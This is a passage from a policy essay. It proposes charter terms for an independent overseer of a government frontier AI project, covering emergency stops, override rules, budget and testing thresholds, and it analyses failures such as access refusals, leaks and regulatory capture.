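7. **Emergency stop.** Any resident inspector can halt a task for 72 hours. A longer stop needs a vote of the members.
8. **Override.** Only the president can overrule a refusal or a stop, in writing, with reasons to Congress within 48 hours and a public summary within 30 days.
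9. **Publication.** The overseer reports every three months, with a classified annex for Congress, and lists every request for access that the project refused or left unanswered.
10. **Budget.** Congress gives the overseer 1% of the project's spending, available for three years at a time.
11. **Empty seats.** Members may stay for up to a year after their terms end. Two members make a quorum, and below that the chief inspector exercises all the overseer's powers.

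The doubling in item 6 is a cautious choice. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for new tests at every doubling of effective computing power (which also counts better algorithms), while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. If the project grew very quickly, the overseer might need to raise the threshold to have time to test each model properly.

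### Likely failures and their early signs

The Board's access problems began with late answers and turned into open refusals within about six months, so someone watching response times would have had some warning. Other failures should also show signs before they become serious.

| Failure | Early sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Seats stay empty | No nominee six months before a term ends | Prepare the alternates and tell the Senate |
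| Access shrinks | Slower answers, then blacked-out passages and cancelled invitations | Publish response times and enforce the next-step rule |
| Work moves out of reach | New contractors, sites or programme names that the overseer first hears about from others | Compare the project's spending and computer use with the work inspectors can see |
| The project's superiors absorb the overseer | Requests for informal briefings, or staff on loan to the White House | Put all such contacts in writing and report them to Congress |
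| Reports stop mattering | Late publication, growing annexes or old recommendations still open | Ask Congress for a hearing on the oldest items |
| Members fall out | Split votes on routine matters and experienced staff leaving | Bring in outside reviewers, as the Board did in 2018 |
| Approval becomes automatic | A long run of approvals without conditions | Ask a second team to repeat a sample of the tests |

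A long run of approvals could also mean the project is doing good work. Repeating the tests is the only reliable way to tell whether it is.

### Delay, leaks and capture

Officials in a race will object first to the delay. Under the charter, six approvals a year at 14 days each would take 84 days, or 168 if the overseer extended every one. A project with a narrow lead could lose it in that time. Much of the review would overlap with other work, and resident inspectors who had followed the training would already know something about the model. Finding a fault early can also save time later. But some delay would remain, and a government that won't accept any should not claim to have an overseer.

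Security officials can also reasonably object that each inspector could know more than almost any employee, because compartmentalisation would not confine inspectors to one task. Although a few inspectors add little to the number of people with access, each would be extremely valuable to a spy. The overseer can reduce this danger by dividing clearances so that its inspectors together cover every part of the project but none has access to all of it.

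Capture is the hardest problem. Most of the people best able to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them, and many who join the overseer will want to go back. An inspector who hopes to work for the project later has a reason to go easy on it. A two-year ban on moving to the project or its contractors would help, but it would put off good candidates, so the overseer would have to pay well. If the project spent $20 billion a year, the overseer's 1% would be $200 million, enough to employ 100 engineers at a full cost of $1 million each and leave $100 million for testing.
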